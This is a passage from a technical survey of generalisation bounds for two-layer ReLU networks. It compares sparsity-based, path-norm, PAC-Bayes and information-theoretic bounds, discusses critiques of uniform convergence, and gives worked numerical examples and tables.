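The first row holds because the complexity never exceeds the largest output. Sparsity reduces the bound by a factor of 5.7, but the factor ln^1.5(2n) is about 55. So unless the network is sparse on the whole ball, the best proved bound that uses sparsity is worse than the one that ignores it.

Ignoring constants, the sparse bound is smaller than the neuron-by-neuron one only if m/k exceeds ln³(2n), which is about 3,050 for a million examples. The sparse bound must also be smaller than k, which requires m/k to be below n/ln³(2n), or about 330 for a million examples. No network can satisfy both conditions until n passes about 35 million, so below that one of the two elementary bounds is always smaller than the sparse bound.

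The constants raise that threshold much further. For networks without biases, Li and colleagues' proof has a constant of about 217 in front of the logarithmic factor, so the sparse bound becomes the smallest of the three only beyond about 4·10¹⁸ examples. Their theorem is therefore useful for showing how fast the complexity grows with m, k and n, but it would not give a smaller bound than the other two for any network that people train today.

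The path-norm bound, 2κR/√n, never exceeds the neuron-by-neuron bound and is often much smaller. The ratio κ/W is the number of neurons of the largest size that would have the same total path norm. In the running example, the path-norm bound is always below Li and colleagues' bound, even with constants omitted, and is below the conjectured bound when κ/W is less than about 360.

Suppose the k-th largest of the 4,096 neurons has size W/k. Then κ is about 8.9·W, and the path-norm bound is 0.018, a fortieth of the conjectured value.

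The counting argument also works with unequal sizes. For networks without biases, it can replace √m·W with the square root of the sum of the squared sizes, which is about 1.28·W here. Before any logarithmic factor, this gives 1.28 · √(128/1,000,000), or about 0.015. So even a perfect version of the sparse argument would hardly improve on the path norm for this network.

### Dividing by the margin

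Lower complexity helps a classifier only if its margins shrink by a smaller factor. With at most k active neurons, a network's output and margins cannot exceed k(WR + B). Without biases, the largest possible margin is kWR. Dividing k by 4 halves the conjectured complexity but reduces the largest possible margin to a quarter.

At γ = kWR, the term (2/γ)·R_S(F) in the margin bound becomes 2√(m/(kn)) under the conjecture, which increases as k falls. Li and colleagues' bound has an extra factor of ln^1.5(2n). Here are the values for 4,096 neurons and a million examples.

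| k | Conjecture | Li and colleagues, constants omitted | Neuron by neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.006 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 0.011 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 0.023 | 1.3 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.045 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

These are the best cases. If the margin is only a tenth of the largest possible value, every entry is ten times larger.

For fixed γ and W, the conjectured term shrinks in proportion to √k as k falls. But to keep a margin of γ, the active neurons must contribute at least γ/k each on average, which requires W to be at least γ/(kR). Once k is small enough to reach that limit, reducing it further forces W to grow, and the bound gets worse.

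Li and colleagues show that this is more than a weakness of the margin bound. They divide every output by k(WR + B), so that it lies between −1 and 1, and use a loss that falls in a straight line from 1 at y f(x) = −1 to 0 at y f(x) = 1. They then ask by how much the expected loss of a learning method must exceed that of the best network in the class, for the least favourable distribution of inputs and labels. This is an agnostic setting, meaning that no network in the class has to fit the labels perfectly. If the allowed inputs fill the ball, B lies between 0.87·WR and WR, and d is large enough for the caps, the smallest achievable excess is of order

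min{1, √(m/(kn))}

up to a factor of ln^1.5(2n). To bring the excess down to ε takes a number of examples of order m/(kε²), again up to logarithms, so halving k doubles it.

The proof of the lower bound makes the label at the centre of each of the m/k caps a nearly fair coin flip that slightly favours +1 or −1. Only about nk/m examples fall on each cap, so a bias of order √(m/(kn)) is too small to detect reliably. Every learning method therefore gets the favoured label wrong on a substantial share of the caps, whether or not it outputs a network from the class.

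The constant in the lower bound is only about 0.0002, so the result shows how the difficulty scales but gives little information about its size. It covers only this loss and leaves open how many examples are necessary when some network in the class fits the labels exactly.

Mixture-of-experts models, in which a router passes each input to k of K smaller networks called experts, have a similar limit. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo, 2026) bounds the squared error of estimating such a model from n noisy examples. The bound is of order (K·p + g)/n up to logarithmic factors, where p is the number of parameters in one expert and g the number in the router. This is the same rate as when all K experts process every input, apart from an extra term for choosing the experts, which for a linear router is no larger than the g term. The rate depends on K because every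 expert is active on some inputs, so all K have to be estimated from the data.

For linear experts, Ghosh and colleagues also prove that no estimator can achieve a worst-case error below order K·p/n. In this worst case, each expert has its own group of inputs, much like the groups of neurons in Li and colleagues' construction. Their experiments use four experts and test only how the error falls with n, so only the proofs support the dependence on K.

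### Examples and computing time

A bound on the number of examples doesn't mean that an algorithm can find a good network quickly. Awasthi and colleagues show that networks with only one active neuron per input can compute parities (whether the number of chosen bits that are set is even or odd) if the input also includes the products of pairs of bits. If the distribution of inputs is arbitrary, an algorithm that learns such networks using only approximate averages of the data needs either a number of averages exponential in √d or exponentially accurate ones.

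Sparsity reduces computing time when the inputs are uniformly random strings of +1 and −1. For fixed accuracy and fixed limits W and B, Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm takes time d^poly(k ln(dm)), which is only slightly more than polynomial when k is constant. The algorithm fits a low-degree polynomial to the data, and it still works if more than k neurons are active on a very small fraction of inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can learn networks without the sparsity limit this quickly, even on uniformly random inputs.

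## Can a bound use the active neurons of one trained network?

Li and colleagues proved their bound for a class of networks that each have at most k active neurons on every allowed input. For one trained network, we observe only how many neurons are active on each of its n training inputs.

Wei and Ma (2020), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, showed how to use such observations in a bound. They change the loss so that an example also counts as an error if the observed property fails on it. The definition of the new loss doesn't depend on the sample, so we can bound the new loss for a class chosen in advance. If the property holds on every training example, the training loss stays the same.

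A bound can use the active neurons of one trained network only if the pattern of active neurons stays the same under small changes to the weights. Suppose w_j·x = −0.001 on an input x of length 1. Changing w_j by 0.002 can switch the neuron on, so two nearly identical networks can have different counts of active neurons. If w_j·x = −0.5, the neuron stays off on x under any change to w_j shorter than 0.5.

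### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound rewards a network for tolerating such changes. It applies to a random network instead of a single one. Before seeing the data, we choose a probability distribution P over weight settings, called the prior. After training, we choose a second distribution Q, usually by adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ to every trained weight. David McAllester's theorem from 1998 then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q at once,

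average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))).

The KL divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the price of letting Q depend on the data. It is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q favours settings that are unlikely under P. If the prior is also Gaussian with standard deviation τ, then

KL(Q‖P) = D²/(2τ²),

where D is the Euclidean distance from the centre of the prior to the trained weights. Suppose that D = 10 and n = 10,000. With τ = 0.1, the KL divergence is 5,000 and the square-root term is 0.50. With τ = 0.3, they are 556 and 0.17. More noise lowers the price but can raise the average training error, so the bound is smallest for networks that still classify well with a lot of noise in their weights.

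Rescaling a neuron can change both D and the distance from the starting weights without changing the function. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) addresses this by comparing P and Q only through quantities that rescaling does not affect. This can lower the KL divergence and never raises it.

### Back to the original network

McAllester's theorem bounds the average error of the noisy copies, but people use the network without noise. Converting this into a bound for the original network is called derandomising. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) points out that the simplest way to do this relies on convexity, which neural networks lack. Another way is to use margins.

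This section uses the version in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019). A network is noise-resilient on an input if, with probability at least 1 − 1/√n, the noise changes its margin on that input by at most θ/2. The argument has three steps.

1. If the original network misclassifies a new input, its margin there is at most 0. If it is also noise-resilient there, nearly all noisy copies have a margin of at most θ/2.
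2. The PAC-Bayes theorem limits how much more often noisy copies have such small margins on new data than on the training data.
3. If most noisy copies have a margin of at most θ/2 on a training input and the network is noise-resilient there, the original has a margin of at most θ.

The test error of the original network is therefore at most its margin error at θ, plus a KL term, plus the share of training inputs and the share of new inputs on which it is not noise-resilient. The KL term is about 2.8 times the one in McAllester's theorem. We can bound the share of training inputs by checking the network on them. To bound the share of new inputs, Nagarajan and Kolter apply the same three steps to whatever property makes the network noise-resilient.

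Later work has reduced how much derandomising loosens a bound. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, obtained bounds for single classifiers up to twice as tight as those of popular methods, though sometimes with lower accuracy. Their numerical bounds are for majority votes and do not use activation patterns.

### When every neuron must keep its state

Nagarajan and Kolter applied their method to deep ReLU networks by requiring that noise switch no neuron on or off on any training input. This makes the effect of noise easy to follow. But the noise scale τ must be small compared with the smallest |w_j·x| over all neurons and all training inputs, and the bound grows like the inverse of that minimum.

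With 1,000 neurons and 55,000 inputs, there are 55 million such values. If they followed a standard normal distribution, the smallest absolute value would be about 2·10⁻⁸.

Nagarajan and Kolter measured the parts of their bound on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using networks with 40 neurons per layer. The part with the smallest neuron input was by far the largest, while the others were typically between 1 and 100. Leaving out the 5% of training images with the smallest values reduced it to about 10⁴, and leaving out the half of the neurons closest to zero on each image reduced it to about 100, but neither change gives a valid bound. The full bound was orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones at moderate depth and became smaller than them only at 28 layers.

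A neuron whose input is close to zero should have little effect on a network's stability, because switching it on barely changes the output. Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, account for this by measuring stability with the all-layer margin, the size of the smallest simultaneous disturbance to all layers' outputs that makes the network misclassify an example. For networks with no training errors, their bound grows with the root mean square of the inverse all-layer margins. If 99 examples have margin 1 and one has margin 0.1, this is about 1.4, compared with 10 for the worst example alone. The bound does not diverge when a neuron's input is near zero, but it also doesn't count active neurons.

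### How far below zero the inactive neurons sit

Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, kept Nagarajan and Kolter's derandomising step but relaxed its condition on the neurons. Only those with the most negative pre-activations must stay inactive, and the others may switch on or off.

Choose a number k of neurons that may be active. Let w_max be the length of the longest w_j, and sort the values w_j·x on an input x from largest to smallest. The sparse local radius is

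r_k(x) = max(0, −(the (k + 1)-th largest w_j·x)) / (w_max·R).

It is positive if at least m − k neurons are strictly below zero, and it measures how far below zero they all are, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The stability lemma has a short proof. If no w_j changes by more than ε·w_max, then no w_j·x changes by more than ε·w_max·R. So if r_k(x) ≥ ε, the m − k lowest neurons stay off after the change, and the hidden layer's output on x comes from the same k neurons before and after. Because the ReLU has slope at most 1, the output changes by at most the spectral norm of the change in those k rows of W, times R, even if some of the k neurons switch on or off.

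The bound therefore contains a reduced norm, the largest spectral norm of any k rows of W, instead of the spectral norm of W itself. If 1,000 neurons all have the same incoming weight vector of length 1, the spectral norm is 31.6, but the reduced norm for k = 100 is 10. If the rows still have length 1 but are at right angles to each other, both norms are 1, so sparsity does not reduce this term.

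Checking all sets of rows is impossible in practice, since there are about 5·10²⁰ ways to choose 20 rows out of 100. Muthukumar and Sulam use an upper bound instead,

B_k = w_max·√(1 + μ_k).

For each row, we add up the k − 1 largest absolute values of its inner products with other rows and divide by w_max². The largest result over all rows is μ_k, which is at most k − 1.

### The theorem and the choice of k

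Let V_k be the largest Euclidean length of any k outgoing weights to one output, and let ε and ε′ be the relative sizes of the noise in the hidden and output layers. For one hidden layer, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ margin error at θ + 2 · (share of training examples with r_k(x) < 3ε) + Õ(√(KL/n)),

where θ = 4·V_k·B_k·R·((1 + ε)(1 + ε′) − 1), and Õ hides constants and logarithms.

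The second term penalises training examples on which the pattern is not stable enough. The threshold is 3ε because the radius must be at least ε on new inputs for the argument to hold. The noise moves the radius by at most ε, so the three derandomising steps apply with a clearance of 2ε.

The KL term depends on how much noise the lemma allows. Noise on k rows of d weights has a spectral norm of about τ(√k + √d), and this must stay below ε·B_k. The theorem expresses this through an effective width,

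d_eff = (k ln m + d ln d)/2,

with τ roughly proportional to ε·w_max/√d_eff. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the input part is large whatever the sparsity. With m = 100, reducing k from 100 to 20 lowers d_eff only from 2,843 to 2,659. With m = 1,000, reducing k from 1,000 to 100 lowers it from 6,066 to 2,958, which reduces the KL term by about 30% if ε stays the same.

The best k depends on how far below zero the inactive neurons' values of w_j·x are. Suppose that R = w_max = 1 and that five neurons have w_j·x equal to 0.8, 0.3, −0.1, −0.5 and −0.6.

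| k | Radius | Largest ε that passes | Largest possible B_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 5 | no condition | no limit | 2.24 |

Although only two neurons are active, choosing k = 3 instead of k = 2 allows five times as much noise and raises the limit on B_k by only 22%. In general, a smaller k lowers θ and therefore the margin error, but more examples fail the radius test. At k = m, no example can fail the test, but the bound makes no use of sparsity.

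For each training input, Muthukumar and Sulam find the smallest k that passes, then choose a value that works for all but a small share of inputs. They can choose it this way because they prove the bound for a grid of values at once, as with the path norm.

### Results on MNIST

Muthukumar and Sulam trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 to 1,000 neurons on MNIST. They held out 5,000 of the 60,000 training images for validation and trained on 20% to 100% of the remaining 55,000. They ran stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for 5,000 steps, with 100 images per step and a learning rate of 0.01. Even the narrowest network had 79,400 weights, more than the number of images.

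The experiments compared two priors, one centred at zero weights and the other at a network trained on 5% of the training data. The second prior is valid as long as the bound's error terms use only the other 95%. In both cases, a penalty during training pulled the weights towards the prior's centre. The penalty was as strong as a weight decay of 1, about 10,000 times the value common for image classifiers.

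| Prior | Width 100 | Larger widths, up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred at zero | close to 1 | controlled, not reported as below 1 |
| Trained on 5% of the data | below 1 | controlled, not reported as below 1 |

So only the smallest network with the trained prior clearly had a non-vacuous bound. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), most non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds apply to random networks, but in 2022 Biggs and Guedj obtained some for original, noise-free networks with one hidden layer of a special form, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

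The prior matters so much because the bound can be below 1 only if W ends up within about 1.4·w_max of the prior's centre in Frobenius norm, whatever the width. This limit follows from the theorem's constants. At n = 55,000 and 95% confidence, the full version of the bound is at least 0.08 even if the KL divergence is zero, and it rises above 1 once the hidden layer's KL divergence reaches about 3,200. The threshold θ exceeds every possible margin once ε reaches 0.5, so ε must be below 0.5. The noise on one neuron's 784 incoming weights has a length of about 28τ, which must stay below ε·w_max. A hidden layer of 100 neurons with incoming weights of equal length is 10·w_max from a prior centred at zero.

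Muthukumar and Sulam also measured the share of neurons outside the stable inactive set, which is k/m for one hidden layer. At ε = 10⁻⁴, this share was smaller in wider networks, which they suggest is why their bounds grow slowly with width. But at that noise level, a bound below 1 would require W to be within about 0.0003·w_max of the prior's centre. The share also differed less between widths at larger ε, so these measurements give little evidence of how much sparsity helps at noise levels where the bound is useful.

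### Active neurons along the training path

Information-theoretic bounds instead use the mutual information I between the trained weights and the training sample. If I is small, the weights contain little information about the sample, so the network cannot have fitted the sample's peculiarities. If the loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter s, the average generalisation gap for a sample of n examples is at most √(2s²I/n).

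Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, bounded the information that the weights carry about the sample, step by step along the path of SGD. Because this information can be large, they add imaginary noise to each step, and the bound gains a term that measures how sensitive the final loss is to noise in the weights.

For two-layer ReLU networks, they take inputs of length 1, the loss ½(y − f(x))², and outgoing weights fixed at ±1/√m. Let p_t be the share of neurons active on an example at step t. An inactive neuron has zero gradient, so the squared length of the gradient is 2p_t times the loss. The curvature of the loss, summed over all weights, is exactly the active share. If T is the number of steps and λ_t the learning rate, the average gap is at most

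3 · [ p_T · (s²T/(4n)) · Σ_t λ_t² · (p_t × loss at step t) ]^(1/3),

with p_T and the products p_t × loss averaged over examples and training runs.

If the active share is a constant p, the bound is proportional to p^(2/3), so reducing p from 50% to 3% divides the bound by about 6.5. For example, if s = 1, the loss averages 0.1, n = 55,000, T = 5,000 and λ_t = 0.01, the bound is about 0.20 with 50% of the neurons active and 0.03 with 3%.

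This bound uses only average activity during training, so it does not require a guarantee about all inputs or a stable activation pattern. But it bounds the generalisation gap averaged over training samples, not the gap of one given network. It applies only to regression with a trained hidden layer and fixed output weights, and for a fixed number of training steps it shrinks only like n^(−1/3). Its derivation also assumes a twice-differentiable loss, which the ReLU's kink violates.

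### Counting occupied activation regions

We can count the distinct activation patterns that occur in the data instead of the active neurons. Inputs with the same active neurons form a region in which the network is linear in x. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) listed a generalisation bound based on the density of these regions as future work. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues proved a generalisation bound that depends on the regions the data occupy in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (June 2026).

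They study regression with weight decay. The inputs are fixed, each response is a true value plus random noise, and training ends at a local minimum of the penalised loss. Their bound depends on an effective dimension D_eff, which measures how many directions in weight space the data determine. For a model that is linear in its weights, each direction adds (a/(a + λ))² to D_eff, where a is the strength of the data in that direction and λ is the weight decay. For example, a model with three weights, strengths 1, 0.1 and 0.001, and λ = 0.01 has an effective dimension of about 1.8.

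For noise of variance 1, with D the average effective dimension, the average gap in half the squared error is at most

√(8 · (average training loss) · D/n) + 2D/n.

For a ReLU network, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is linear in x within each region, so nearby inputs in the same region have similar gradients. A few representative gradients can therefore approximate the gradients at all the data points. If the data occupy M regions and the gradients in each lie within a distance ρ of one representative, D_eff is at most M + ρ²/λ, times a factor for the curvature of the loss. With 20 tight clusters (M = 20), ρ = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, the bound is 20.1 before the curvature factor, regardless of the number of neurons in the network.

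With D = 20, n = 10,000 and an average training loss of 0.5, the bound is 0.093. The exact gap for ordinary linear regression with 20 weights is 0.002 at these values. The bound is therefore far from tight here, although it does not grow with the number of weights.

Kharel and colleagues measured M, the number of occupied regions, for a network with 512 neurons and 51,712 weights, trained on 2,048 points from a four-dimensional surface in 100 dimensions. M was orders of magnitude smaller than the number of weights. Part of this gap is automatic, since 2,048 points can occupy at most 2,048 regions. The bound depends on how M compares with n.

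The result compares the training loss with the loss on fresh noisy responses at the same inputs, so it doesn't bound the error at new inputs. It also assumes that the fitted predictions vary smoothly with the responses, and it needs extra conditions for ReLU networks because ReLU has a kink at zero. Kharel and colleagues write that bounding the number of occupied regions in advance, without strong assumptions, is still a major open problem, so for now M has to be measured on the trained network.

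## When does the one-over-square-root rate hold?

With more data, the path-norm bound

test error ≤ margin error at γ + 4κR/(γ√n) + 3 √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

falls towards the margin error like 1/√n, but only if the ratio κR/γ stays fixed as n grows. The proof also relies on several other conditions, and some are easier to meet than others.

### What the rate requires

The training examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as the new data. Symmetrisation swaps training examples one at a time, which is not possible when some are copies of others. If a sample of 10,000 images consists of 1,000 independent images repeated ten times, the bound holds only with n = 1,000. For κ = 7 and R = γ = 1, the leading term is then 0.89 instead of 0.28. A larger n does not correct for a change in distribution. If 5% of new examples come from a source that the training data lack, the network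 may get all of them wrong.

In the path-norm bound, the root mean square length of the training inputs can replace R, so the inputs need not be bounded. The rate slows only if this length grows with n. For example, if the probability that an input is longer than t falls like t^(−4/3), the sum of squared lengths typically grows like n^(3/2), and the leading term falls like n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2).

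The class must be fixed before anyone sees the data, or the bound must cover a grid of classes, which loosens it. Using too large a class loosens it much more. *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function* (Nguwi and Privault, 2026) studies two-layer networks with smooth activations and inputs of length at most 1. Its bound on the gap between average and expected loss has order 1/√n when the average is taken over data independent of training. When the average is taken over the training data, the bound has order n^(−1/(d + c)), where d is the number of inputs and c the number of outputs, because it covers every function of limited slope, not just two-layer networks. With ten inputs and one output, halving this second bound takes 2,048 times as much data.

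The contraction lemma requires a loss with bounded slope, so it does not apply to the 0–1 error, which jumps. A steeper loss increases the constant but does not change the rate. For κR = 7, the logistic loss has slope at most 1, while the squared error (f(x) − y)² has slope up to 16, which makes the complexity term 16 times larger than with the logistic loss.

If the remaining factor, the ratio κR/γ, grows like n^a, the leading term changes like n^(a − 1/2). The table starts from a ratio of 7 at n = 10,000.

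| Growth of κR/γ | n = 10,000 | n = 160,000 | n = 2,560,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.018 |
| like n^(1/4) | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| like n^(1/2) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

If the numerator grows like n^(1/4), halving the term takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times, and if it grows like n^(1/2), more data does not shrink the term.

### Norms that grow with the sample

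*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) reports measurements of this growth. The experiments trained ReLU networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, one image at a time and without weight decay, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As n grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the distance between the trained and starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Two published margin bounds therefore increased with n, at least as fast as n^0.68.

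A different choice of γ did not help. With γ set to the median training margin, which already puts half the training images below the threshold, the bounds still grew like n^0.48. Measuring distance from a better centre than the starting weights did not help either, because networks trained from the same start on two different samples also ended up further apart as n grew.

The result depends on the batch size. With batches of 32 images, the bounds fell like n^(−0.23), while the test error fell faster, like n^(−0.44). With n fixed at 16,384, smaller batches raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude but slightly lowered the test error.

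The problem is less severe for networks with one hidden layer. With 50,000 neurons, the bounds fell at best like n^(−0.066), while the test error fell like n^(−0.35). Because the margin was fixed, the norms in the numerator must have grown roughly like n^0.43, close to the n^0.5 growth that would cancel the rate completely. These were norms of whole layers, such as the Frobenius distance from initialisation. Nagarajan and Kolter did not measure the path norm or Lei and Xie's path norm from initialisation, both of which can be much smaller.

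### A case where every two-sided uniform bound fails

Better norms would not always help. A two-sided uniform bound limits |test error − training error| for all functions in a class at once, and Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which every such bound is nearly vacuous even though a linear classifier has a tiny test error.

Each input has a signal part 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and a noise part with D coordinates, each Gaussian with variance 32/D. Training takes one gradient step from zero, which gives the weights 2n·u on the signal and Σ_i y_i·(noise of example i) on the noise.

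Suppose D = 1,000n. On a new example, the signal adds 4 to the margin and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier misclassifies about one in 25,000. On a training example, the classifier has also memorised the noise, which adds about 32 and brings the margin to about 36.

Flipping the sign of every noise part in the training set S, while keeping the labels, gives a set S′ that is as likely a sample as S, because the Gaussian is symmetric. But the classifier trained on S has margins of about 4 − 32 = −28 on S′, so it gets every example wrong. A uniform bound may fail on a small share δ of samples, but on the rest it must hold for every classifier in the class. For most S, the bound must therefore hold on both S and S′, and so must cover the gap between this classifier's test error, which is near 0, and its error of 1 on S′. This makes the bound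 close to 1, even if the class contains only classifiers with tiny test errors that this training method produces.

A norm-based bound fails in the same way. The weight vector has length about 6√n and the inputs have length about 5.7, so the usual margin bound for linear classifiers has a complexity term of 2·6√n·5.7/(36√n), or about 1.9, for every n. Two ReLU neurons can compute the same function.

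Nagarajan and Kolter support the two-layer version with an experiment, not a proof. They trained networks with 100,000 ReLU neurons on n examples, with n between 4,096 and 65,536. The inputs had 1,000 dimensions and lay on two spheres, with radius 1 for one class and 1.1 for the other. The test error fell like n^(−0.5). They then moved each training point to the other sphere and flipped its label, which gives an equally likely sample. The networks misclassified all of these points.

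This experiment also puts a lower limit on the path norm. Let B be the sum of the last two terms in the path-norm bound. At most 1% of the training points in S have a margin below γ = 10, so the average ramp loss on new data is at most 0.01 + B. The bound also holds in the other direction, and the ramp loss is 1 on the moved points, so the average on new data is also at least 1 − B. Both can hold only if B is at least 0.495. This requires κR/γ to be at least about 0.12·√n, or 31 at the largest sample size, whatever weights are used to represent these trained functions.

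### Replies to the critique

The argument applies only to two-sided bounds. Every classifier in the constructed class has a tiny test error, so its test error cannot exceed its training error by much, and a one-sided bound holds trivially. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledged this, but pointed out that the existing tools, including PAC-Bayes bounds, all bound the gap in both directions. They left open the possibility that uniform bounds work for networks trained with weight decay.

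*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) keeps uniform bounds but applies them to a substitute for the trained classifier. In its example, inputs are strings of b random bits, and the trained classifier errs only on strings obtained by flipping every bit of a training string. With n training strings, its test error is at most n/2^b, but it misclassifies all the flipped strings, so uniform bounds fail when applied to it directly.

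The substitute redraws the first k bits of every training input at random. It behaves almost the same on training and new data, but it no longer misclassifies the set of opposites. For n = 1,000 and b = 100, the paper's bound on the average gap of the original classifier is 0.014 if the substitute redraws 20 bits and 0.00001 if it redraws 30. Finding such a substitute for a real network is difficult, and this one was chosen with exact knowledge of where the classifier fails.

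Another reply is to compare only functions that fit the sample perfectly. This excludes the classifier trained on S from the comparison on S′, which it does not fit. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) studies a linear regression problem where bounds based on the norm alone cannot show any learning, and proves that a uniform bound over low-norm predictors with zero training error does. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) proves a more general guarantee for linear regression with Gaussian data. It covers any class of predictors that fit the sample and depends on the class's Gaussian width, a measure of how far the class extends on average in a random direction. Neither result covers networks.

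*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) instead requires a single hypothesis class to work for two distributions with opposite signals, since the correct signal is not known in advance. Under this requirement, one-sided uniform bounds also fail. So do bounds that shrink like a power of 1/γ, which cannot get below a constant even for the classifier with the largest possible margin.

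That classifier still does well on new data. Glasgow and colleagues proved this for a linear problem and for two-layer networks with activation max(0, z)^h, where h lies strictly between 1 and 2. The network result requires the signal-to-noise ratio n/(dσ²) to exceed 2^(1 + 2/h) − 4, where σ is the noise level per coordinate. Uniform bounds fail when the ratio is below 4. For h = 1.5, a network with nearly the largest margin therefore generalises at ratios between 1.04 and 4, while one with a constant fraction of that margin may not. For the ordinary ReLU, h = 1, both thresholds equal 4, so they do not expect such a gap in their problem. The sphere experiment did use ReLU networks, but on different data.

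*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, when the network is overparameterised, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained network can be tight for all training algorithms and all distributions. This result applies to every margin bound, although a margin bound can still be tight for some algorithms and distributions.

Authors still interpret the critique differently. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) calls uniform bounds vacuous at practical scale and cites the critique as an argument that they are not enough. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) treats it as a limitation in specific learning settings and then develops norm-based bounds. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, cite results on both sides and consider it unclear whether such explanations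 apply to practical networks.

Nagarajan and Kolter suggested algorithmic stability as an alternative to uniform bounds. An algorithm is β-stable if replacing one training example changes its loss on any example by at most β. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) shows that, for losses between 0 and M, the largest possible generalisation gap at failure probability e^(−p) is of order min{M, βp + M√(p/n)}. Stability therefore does not, in general, give a rate faster than 1/√n. Even an algorithm that ignores its data, for which β = 0, returns a classifier whose error on n examples fluctuates by order 1/√n.

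### Why few errors give a faster rate

A classifier with test error ε gets n independent examples all right with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). With N classifiers fixed in advance, the probability that any of those with test error above ε does so is at most N·e^(−εn). Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier with no training errors has a test error of at most

ln(N/δ)/n.

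For a million classifiers, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound for a classifier with zero training error is 0.0017, whereas the general bound for finite classes is 0.030. Between these cases, the training error of a classifier with test error p fluctuates by about √(p/n), so the gap between training and test error should shrink as the test error does. Bounds that shrink in this way are called first-order bounds.

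Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved the best possible first-order bound for linear classifiers. Take weight vectors of length 1 and inputs of length at most 1, and let L be the share of training examples with margin at most γ. For some constant C, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such classifier and every γ between 1/√n and 1 satisfy

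test error ≤ L + C·[ √( L·(ln(e/L)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n) ) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ].

If L = 0, only the last two terms remain, and the bound is of order 1/(γ²n) up to a logarithm. If L is a constant, it is of order 1/(γ√n). The table gives the terms for γ = 0.1 and n = 1,000,000, with C = 1 and without the terms in δ. For the same γ and n, the 1/(γ√n) term in the ordinary margin bound is 0.010.

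| L | Square-root term | Remaining term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 | 0.0019 |
| 0.01 | 0.0024 | 0.0010 | 0.0034 |
| 0.1 | 0.0057 | 0.0010 | 0.0068 |

Earlier bounds had ln n in place of ln(e/L), and a 2020 lower bound by Grønlund and colleagues had already shown that the smaller logarithm is necessary. The upper bound's proof rounds each weight vector at random to one of e^(ck) points in k dimensions, for some constant c, where k is about 1/γ² times a logarithm. The number of points does not depend on the input dimension. Rounding pushes some examples across the margin threshold. Earlier proofs counted all of them toward the bound, but Larsen and Schalburg showed that rounding moves about the same fraction of new examples as of training examples, so most of the effect cancels.

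The same idea gave Larsen and Schalburg their November 2025 bound for voting classifiers. For N base classifiers with outputs of ±1, nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and margins θ above √(e·ln N/n), the bound is

test error ≤ L + C·[ √( L·(ln(e/L)·ln N/(θ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n) ) + ln(θ²n/ln N)·ln N/(θ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ],

where L is now the share of training examples with margin at most θ. This is also tight, except possibly when n is more than exponentially large in a power of N.

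### Fixed and trained hidden layers

Suppose the hidden weights of a two-layer network are random or come from other data. The network is then a linear classifier on the hidden layer's output φ(x), the list of the m values max(0, w_j·x). If φ(x) has length at most A on every allowed input, the halfspace bound applies with γ/(‖v‖A) in place of γ. The table above then describes a network with ‖v‖A/γ = 10. The bound depends on the width m only through A and ‖v‖.

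The voting bound applies directly if the neurons output ±1. The network is then a vote among N = 2m classifiers, the neurons and their negatives, with θ = γ/Σ_j |v_j|. A ReLU neuron with outputs between 0 and a needs one more step. Its output is an average of threshold units:

max(0, z) = a/2 + ½·∫₀^a sign(max(0, z) − t) dt.

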